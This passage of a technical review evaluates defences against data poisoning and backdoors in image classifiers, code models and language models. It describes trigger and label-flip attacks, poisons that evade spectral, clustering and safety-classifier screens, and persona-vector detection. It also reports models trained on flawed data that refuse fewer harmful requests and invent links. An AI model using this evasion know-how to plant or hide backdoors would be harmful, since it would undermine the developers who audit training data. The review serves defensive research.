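Khaddaj and colleagues tested the algorithm against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each attack. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger. An unaffected model would score about 86%.

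| Attack | Poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Tran and colleagues | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label 1 | 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
| Dirty-label 2 | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | – | 86% | 83% |
| Dirty-label 3 | 1.5% | 50% | 49% | 78% | 45% | 86% | 84% |
| Dirty-label 4 | 5% | 11% | 11% | 13% | – | 85% | 84% |
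| Clean-label, altered images | 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 81% | 86% | 84% |
| Clean-label, altered images | 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 51% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that worked well against all eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on the first six but much worse on the last. The strongest-feature method removed 10% of the data, or 20% for the second attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images must have been clean.

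The second attack also revealed a weakness in the assumption. Half of the data contained enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor completely, so adding more did not change the margin, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates distinguished poisons from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. A defender would have to choose the subset size without knowing how much poison there is.

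A natural shortcut could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a shortcut would make a more effective backdoor than the planted one, so a defence has no reason to flag the planted one first. This reply is good if the aim is to make the model hard to manipulate, but it does not help a defender who wants to identify a malicious contributor. The algorithm could also use up its removal budget on the natural group and leave the poison in place. An attacker only needs a trigger that works often enough, which need not be the strongest feature.

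### Natural triggers in real datasets

Huang and colleagues found what appears to be such a shortcut in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, although they had not planted any poison in it. Their detector measures the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch and compares it with the same distance for those neighbours. An image in an unusually sparse region gets a high score.

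Among the highest-scoring images, Huang and colleagues found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" and similar pictures of a birthday cake that all had the same caption. That caption appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the dataset. A random batch of 2,048 would contain it less than once on average, which may explain why such a repetitive group looked sparse.

To test whether the cake worked as a trigger, they optimised a pattern to make other images match the cake caption. The pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images with their own model. A pattern recovered from a public model trained on a larger collection worked on 98.9%. As a control, they optimised two patterns for "great white shark", which worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from a real cake image, while the control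 searches started from random values.

Ordinary objects can also serve as triggers if an attacker changes the labels. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear alongside many others. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. These objects occur together naturally, but an attacker can turn jeans into a trigger by mislabelling the photographs that contain them, without editing any pixels.

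Similar shortcuts cause false alarms when defenders inspect trained models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models in one round of a backdoor-detection competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. A small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird images as "junco".

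Their method treats a trigger as natural if it consists largely of features that distinguish the two classes. It removed 78–100% of one scanner's false alarms but missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. The rule works better for defining features of a class, such as a junco's beak, than for objects such as a birthday cake or a hat, which can become associated with a label without defining the class.

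### Why most flagged examples may be clean

Even a detector that rarely flags clean examples can produce mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 training examples are poisoned, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

| | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 238 |
| Clean | 999,750 | about 9,998 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 10,235 |

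Only 2.3% of the flagged examples are poisoned. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and poison fraction ε, precision is

$$\frac{r\varepsilon}{r\varepsilon + f(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.024%, or one clean example in 4,200, for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned.

If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 226 poisons and 100 clean examples would be flagged by both, raising precision to 69%. But two detectors that look for unusual representations are likely to flag many of the same rare images, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

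Huang and colleagues' tests show the same problem on real data. When 0.01% of 2.3 million image-caption pairs contained a patch trigger, their detector had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.9986. Removing the highest-scoring 10% discarded about 230,000 pairs to catch at most 230 poisoned ones. Removing only the top 1% was enough to stop this attack, but at least 99% of the removed pairs were still clean.

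If the dataset contains no poison, every flag is a false alarm. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all the defences they considered had been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate reported for clean ones.

### The cost of deleting rare examples

Detectors select unusual examples, which may be the only ones from which a model can learn about a rare group. Deleting 1% of a dataset this way may therefore do more harm than deleting a random 1%, which would matter little.

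Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, summarise an argument by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Feldman models a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, some so rare that they contribute only one training example. To classify new members of such a group correctly, a model has to memorise that example, because no other example provides the same information. Together, these rare groups can make up a substantial share of future inputs, so a model that doesn't memorise their examples loses accuracy overall.

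Suppose that each of the 9,998 clean examples flagged above is the only training example from its group, and that each group makes up one in a million future inputs, so that together the groups account for about 1% of inputs. Even if deleting the examples made the model get every member of these groups wrong, overall accuracy would fall by at most about one percentage point. A defender who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss that drop.

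Huang and colleagues found that removing 10% of the poisoned dataset hardly changed average accuracy on seven image collections when the model classified images by matching them with captions. When they instead trained a simple classifier on the model's representations, accuracy fell after filtering for one attack with three triggers, by about three percentage points on average but by about seven on food photographs. These differences may be partly due to chance. The researchers did not report how filtering affected accuracy for rare groups within each collection.

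Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that compressing a model by removing parameters can preserve its overall accuracy while disproportionately harming its performance on unusual examples. Deleting training examples is a different operation, but defenders should likewise measure its effect on each group.

### When the attack targets a natural group

An attacker can also target a rare group without a trigger. In the attacks that Jagielski and colleagues studied, the attacker finds a group by clustering representations, takes similar examples from a separate dataset, and adds them to the training data with wrong labels.

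In one CIFAR-10 test, Jagielski and colleagues added about as many poisoned examples as the targeted group had members. Accuracy on the worst-affected group fell by 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-affected groups, it fell by an average of 62 points, while accuracy on other images fell by only 1.3 points.

Existing detectors provided little protection. The table shows results for a dataset of faces and one of film reviews. "Damage" is the loss of accuracy on the targeted group, in percentage points.

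| Dataset and detector | Poisons found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces, Tran and colleagues | 45% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Reviews, Tran and colleagues | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

In the first row, activation clustering removed about 1,800 of roughly 7,000 images, including all of the few dozen poisoned ones. The targeted group still benefited little, possibly because the filter also removed clean images that the model needed.

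A defence can make the attack worse. TRIM, which repeatedly removes the examples with the highest loss, did so on an artificial dataset where 30 poisons targeted a group of 20 genuine examples. The model learned the poisons' label, so the genuine examples had the higher loss and TRIM removed them. On the face dataset, TRIM eliminated the damage to one group but slightly increased the damage to another.

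Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners cannot resist such an attack. If a learner labels each group using only that group's examples, an attacker can succeed by supplying more wrong labels than correct ones in a group. With $n$ training examples in $k$ groups, at least one group is small enough that an attack with at most $n/k$ poisons succeeds with probability above one half.

Real neural networks also learn from examples outside a group, so the theorem does not fully describe them. Even with twice as many poisons as clean examples, accuracy did not fall to zero on any of the tested groups.

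In 1,626 experiments, Gupta and colleagues tested how group size and model size affect these attacks. They defined groups by annotations, such as the subject of an online comment, and flipped labels within each group. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on online comments, in percentage points, when there were two flipped labels for every correct one.

| Group size | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
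|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 200–5,000 | 27 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| Above 5,000 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

The larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning, most clearly in medium-sized groups. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhism, accuracy fell by 2 points with BERT Tiny and by 82 with BERT Medium. The smallest groups were hard to poison, apparently because the models did not generalize from a few flipped labels to the whole group. A filter that removes genuine examples from such groups could do more harm than this kind of attack.

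However, small groups are not always safe. With only 29 poisons, Jagielski and colleagues cut accuracy on a group of faces by 50 points. They had chosen the group from clusters in the representation, so the model probably already treated its members alike. In tests with linear models on US census data, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* also found no clear relationship between a group's size and the number of poisons needed to attack it.

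The theorem by Jagielski and colleagues applies only to defences that receive no human input. They suggest checking the model on a diverse, carefully labelled validation set, which could reveal that accuracy has collapsed for one group. The defender has to know which groups to include and obtain enough trustworthy examples of each.

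## Language-model training data, where there are no class labels

Most of the detectors described so far sort a training set by label and look for a minority within each class. Activation clustering could do this with film reviews because each was labelled "positive" or "negative". Most training text for language models has no such labels. An instruction-tuning dataset, for example, pairs instructions with written responses to teach a model to carry out requests, and two good responses may share almost no words.

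A language model also produces many more vectors for each example. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. A 200-token example in a model with 32 layers yields 6,400 vectors. The defender therefore has to decide which examples to compare, and at which tokens and layer.

### Choosing a comparison group

Suppose an attacker wants a model to refuse harmless household questions. The dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 are household questions. It also contains 1,000 refusals. Of these, 950 are proper refusals of dangerous requests, and the attacker planted the other 50. One planted example pairs a question about how to dispose of old paint with the response "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Whether this example looks unusual depends on the comparison:

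| Comparison group | Refusals in the group | Does the planted example stand out? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 10% | Hardly |
| The most similar responses | Nearly 100% | No |
| Other household questions | 5% | Yes |
| The model's own answer to the same question | None | Yes, strongly |

The model's own answer seems the best comparison here, but it can also make useful training data look suspicious. If the model has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, the 950 proper refusals differ from its own answers as much as the planted ones do.

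Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about refusals in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. A test on a whole dataset may show that the data reward refusing, but it cannot show whether they reward refusing unsafe requests, which is a safeguard, or refusing ordinary requests for advice, which is a fault.

A comparison group can also be too narrow. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied attacks on a single task, such as writing short verses. Its training sets had 50 clean examples from each of 20 other tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from the target task. A defender who sorted this data by task would have no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones in the target task's group. Compared with the whole dataset, that group might look like just another task.

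Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the trained model instead of the data. They compare it with the original model, from which training started, and find the tasks on which the two models' next-token predictions differ most. They then search the trained model's responses on those tasks for recurring text that never appears in the original model's responses. They also tried to locate the target task from differences in the models' internal vectors, but this worked no better than using the predictions.

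### Choosing the token and the layer

In most language models, the vector at a token depends only on the text up to that point. The vector at the last token of the question about paint is therefore the same whether a refusal or a helpful answer follows. A defender who examines that vector cannot detect a poison that is only in the response.

Averaging over the whole response avoids this but can dilute a short poison. If an attacker's phrase changes the vectors of 10 tokens in a 200-token response, the average moves only a twentieth as far as those vectors do. By the covariance formula, the poisons then add only 1/400 as much variance.

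The right choice depends on what the defender expects to find. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages over all response tokens to measure character traits, which affect the whole response. In one analysis, Bhalla and colleagues instead record each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, so a feature that appears only briefly still counts fully.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) chooses a layer by experiment. It computes a direction for a trait at several layers, shifts the model's activations along each one, and picks the layer where this changes the output most while the text stays coherent. A defender looking for an unknown group can't run this experiment because they have no direction to test, and the best layer for a known trait may not be the layer where the poison is most distinct.

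### Spectral signatures on program code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested how much such choices affect Tran and colleagues' detector. The task was to write short summaries of Python functions. To poison an example, the attacker added a trigger to the function and replaced its summary with "This function is load from the disk safely."

The study used three types of trigger. A fixed trigger was always the same, such as a line of code that has no effect. A grammatical trigger was a randomly generated piece of code that has no effect. An adaptive trigger depended on the function, for example by renaming its variables to suit the context. Each type was tested with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence.

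The summaries are free text, so there are no classes to search separately. The published algorithm still goes through the data label by label, which presumably means that the whole dataset formed one group. The experiment tests the representations, but a defender could have found these poisons immediately by grouping the functions by summary, because at least 1% of the functions had exactly the same one.

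The original detector scores each example by its squared distance from the mean along the top singular vector. Versions for code usually include several vectors. With $k$ of them, a natural form of the score is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v_j\big)^2$$

The study tried seven values of $k$ between 1 and 50, took representations from two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, and removed either 10% or 15% of the data. Combined with the nine attacks, this gave 252 experiments. The table shows the average attack success rate after filtering and retraining:

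| Poison fraction | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

The large difference at 1% is consistent with the covariance formula. For a given gap between the means, a 1% poison adds only about a ninth as much variance as a 10% poison. Many natural directions may then have more variance than the poison direction, in which case a score based on three or fewer vectors will miss it.

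The study recommends more than ten vectors for low poison fractions and at most three for high ones. The evidence for using few vectors is weak, because at poison fractions of 5% and 10% the averages differ by only 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, while their margins of error range from 6 to 12 points.

The number of examples removed also makes the rows hard to compare. When 1% of the data is poisoned, removing 10% takes out ten examples for every poisoned one, so the detector can remove many clean examples and still catch all the poisons. If 10% is poisoned, it can catch them all only by removing no clean examples. The detector's better results at 1% may reflect this extra room for error as well as a better choice of $k$.

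Removing more data lowered the attack success rate on average, from 78.4% when 10% was removed to 67.3% when 15% was removed. However, when 1% of the data was poisoned, at least 14 of every 15 examples removed at the 15% setting were clean. The quality of the summaries changed little.

The next table compares attack success rates after filtering under the setting that earlier studies used ($k = 10$) and under the best of the 28 settings for each attack.

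| Trigger | Poison fraction | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The best setting did better in five of the nine attacks, by 50 percentage points on average, but finding it required retraining a model for every setting and measuring the attack. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot do this, so the last column shows what is possible with perfect tuning.

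Detection also depended on which model produced the representations. CodeBERT gave better average results against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5 gave better ones against adaptive triggers. The lengths of the missed functions suggest that natural variation influenced the scores. With 5% adaptive poison and CodeBERT, the missed poisoned functions averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those detected. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter than the detected ones, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59.

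To choose $k$, a defender also needs a rough idea of the poison fraction. The study suggests comparing the model's score on locally held test data with published results. If the test data contain the same poison, a model that has learned the attacker's sentence gets those examples right, which raises its score. With 10% poison, the score for matching the reference summaries rose from 17.7 to about 26. With 1% it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5, so a normal score doesn't rule out a small amount of poison.

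In a smaller test on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison, raising $k$ from 10 to 50 lowered the attack success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical one. The rate for the fixed trigger stayed at 100%. These rates are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that the test used very few examples.

The study also questions the use of recall to compare settings. Across all experiments, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the success of the defence. The share of kept examples that were clean had a correlation of 0.76. If the detector removes a share ρ of the data and has recall $r$, this share is

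$$1 - \frac{(1-r)\,\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

When the poison fraction and removal share are fixed, the expression rises whenever recall rises, so both measures rank the settings identically. The new measure can improve on recall only when researchers compare different poison fractions or removal shares. For example, missing a fifth of the poisons leaves far more poison in the data when ε is 10% than when it is 1%. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they can help researchers but not a defender facing an unknown attack.

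### Four detectors on instruction data

In the code experiments, all the poisons taught the same sentence. Instruction data can influence a model without having anything so obvious in common. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied datasets that made models favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The text looked ordinary, and even a language-model judge that knew how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the examples.

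They also applied activation clustering, Tran and colleagues' detector, SPECTRE, and isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. After applying each filter, they trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining data and prompted it with about 50 questions, such as which religion or country it liked best. The table shows how often it named the attacker's target. Models trained on a clean version of the data never named the target.

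| Target | No filter | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Tran and colleagues | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

After filtering, the attack still succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time. For all four targets, its success rate was lower with activation clustering than with random removal, by 10 percentage points on average. Each rate comes from about 50 questions and one training run, so chance alone can produce differences of this size. If the filter removed much more than 10% of the data, the smaller training set could also explain part of the difference.

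None of the four detectors stopped the attack, but two features of the test limit what follows from this.

Draganov and colleagues took their representations from a general sentence encoder, a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which had not been trained on the suspect data. For trigger-based attacks on images, Tran and colleagues used the network trained on the poisoned data, because learning the backdoor amplifies its signal. A general encoder has not learned the backdoor, so it would not be expected to amplify the signal, and the variety of topics in instruction data could easily hide a weak one. The internal vectors of a model trained on the poisoned data might have given a different result. A defender can't inspect those vectors in GPT-4.1 Mini, which is available only through an outside company's service, but can inspect them in Gemma-3 and OLMo-2,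 two open models that Draganov and colleagues also trained.

**The test data probably had no clean majority.** The study's datasets were entirely poisoned unless stated otherwise, and the description of this test mentions no added clean data. Another defence in the same comparison, tested under the same protocol, filtered a pool that contained only poisoned examples.

The detectors look for a minority that differs from the rest, and a fully poisoned dataset has no such minority. In the covariance formula, the term that reveals the poison is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$, which is zero when ε is 1. Whatever a filter removes, the remaining data are still 100% poison. This matters especially for this attack because its strength depended more on the percentage of poison than on the number of poisoned examples. The four detectors were therefore almost certain to fail, and their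 failure is little evidence of how they would perform if 5% of a dataset were poisoned.

The setting is still realistic if a developer obtains a whole dataset from one untrusted source. The result shows that this developer cannot rely on finding a minority in the data and needs an outside reference.

That other defence suggests the task would remain hard even with clean data present. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on known examples to distinguish clean data from data for each of the four targets. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34% to 56% for the other three targets. Single examples therefore seem to contain only a weak signal, at least for this classifier.

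A signal too weak to identify single examples can still be clear in a whole dataset. Suppose poison shifts the representations by 0.1 standard deviations along some direction. A randomly chosen poisoned example then scores higher along that direction than a clean one only 53% of the time. But the difference between the averages of 10,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples would be about seven times its standard error. A defender with a trusted dataset of the same kind could therefore compare its average representation with that of the suspect dataset, although a harmless difference in topic or style could cause a shift of the same size.

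The amount of poison an attacker needs seems to vary between attacks. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can compromise a language model, however large the training set is. For such an attack, the poison fraction shrinks as the dataset grows, and so does the poison's contribution to the variance that a spectral detector could measure.

Two other recent results make screening and dilution look less reliable. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that a dataset can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model trained on it. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found in small models that adding clean, contrasting data to a weak poison can produce a hidden backdoor.

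### Scoring examples along a known direction

A defender who knows which behaviour to look for does not need most of the data to be clean. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach by representing traits such as "evil" or sycophancy as directions in a model's activations. The direction for a trait is the average activation over responses where the model was prompted to show the trait, minus the average over responses where it was prompted to avoid it.

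Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how the method scores a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$:

$$s(x,y) = v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $a$ is the activation, and $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. A high score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response does. In the earlier example, a "refusal" vector would give a high score to the refusal to answer the question about paint, because the model would normally answer it.

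Unlike a search for an unknown group, this score does not depend on how many poisons there are. Suppose clean and poisoned examples are both normally distributed along $v$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the poisoned mean is 5 units higher. A threshold 3 units above the clean mean then has about a 98% chance of catching each poison and flags about 0.13% of the clean examples. A detector that has to find the direction from the data would have little chance at a poison fraction of 0.1%, where the poisons add only 0.025 to a natural variance of 1. The method can also examine a dataset that is entirely poisoned. However, it can miss a poison if the attacker's aim does not correspond to any of the chosen traits.

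Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" or sycophantic its answers were. The score worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being measured, but was less reliable when they did not, as when the examples were mathematical mistakes and the behaviour was "evil". A simpler version of the score that leaves out the model's own response sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics.

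The simpler version did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that looked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The improvement in safety is small in absolute terms, but scoring 1,000 examples took only 57 seconds, compared with 142 for the full formula and about 1,160 for influence functions.

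### False facts that text filters miss

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on data that contained no harmful content. They trained a model on data stating false outcomes for 12 recent events where it had strongly preferred the true outcome. This training could make the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Text filters flagged very little of the false-fact data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge that scored harmfulness flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of each dataset of openly harmful medical or financial advice. Persona vectors did distinguish the false-fact datasets, which scored higher than matching true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

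As a comparison group, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a matching dataset that stated the true fact in the same style, and they subtracted its score. A defender would normally have no such dataset, and anyone who could write one would already know which claim was false. The experiment shows that the activations contain a signal that the text filters missed, but not that a defender could find it without the matching data. A text judge asked to check facts instead of harmfulness might also have done better.

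The persona vectors did not predict how harmful the data would be, either. The researchers made two versions of each false dataset. For one, they instructed a model to assert the false fact, while the other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two versions scored similarly on every trait. The vectors therefore seem to detect falsehood, while the amount of misalignment also depends on whether the model comes to believe what it has learned to say.

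### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

*Anatomy of Post-Training* describes a way to search preference data without naming a trait in advance. In this data, each prompt has two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones, so each rejected response is a natural comparison for the chosen one.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the responses with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large collection. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusal or religious language. The method groups related features and measures how much more often each group appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. For a cluster of examples $B$ and a group of features $m$, it then calculates

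$$\Delta_{B,m} = \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B \;-\; \text{average of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in example $i$. Subtracting the average outside the cluster matters because chosen responses may activate more features everywhere, for instance because they are longer. A large value means that the data reward or discourage a concept in one context more than in others.

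The search is broader than scoring along one persona vector, but it can find only concepts that the autoencoder's features represent. It also looks for any difference between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not someone planted it. In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in about 5% of the prompts, but they did this to test ways of preventing a model from learning a known trait, using a direction built from separate examples.

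The search was applied to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, and its predictions were checked by training a model. The predicted changes in features explained about 90% of the variation in the observed changes when examples were grouped by the content of the responses, but 58% when they were grouped by the type of prompt. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model was probably harder to measure.

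The search found examples that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests than before. It also found examples that rewarded flattering answers to speculative physics questions, and responses full of web links on sensitive subjects. Nearly all the links the trained model produced were invented.

Finding such a group was not always enough to remove its effect. For one kind of questionable fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues filtered out matching examples, but training still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, which they had not filtered.
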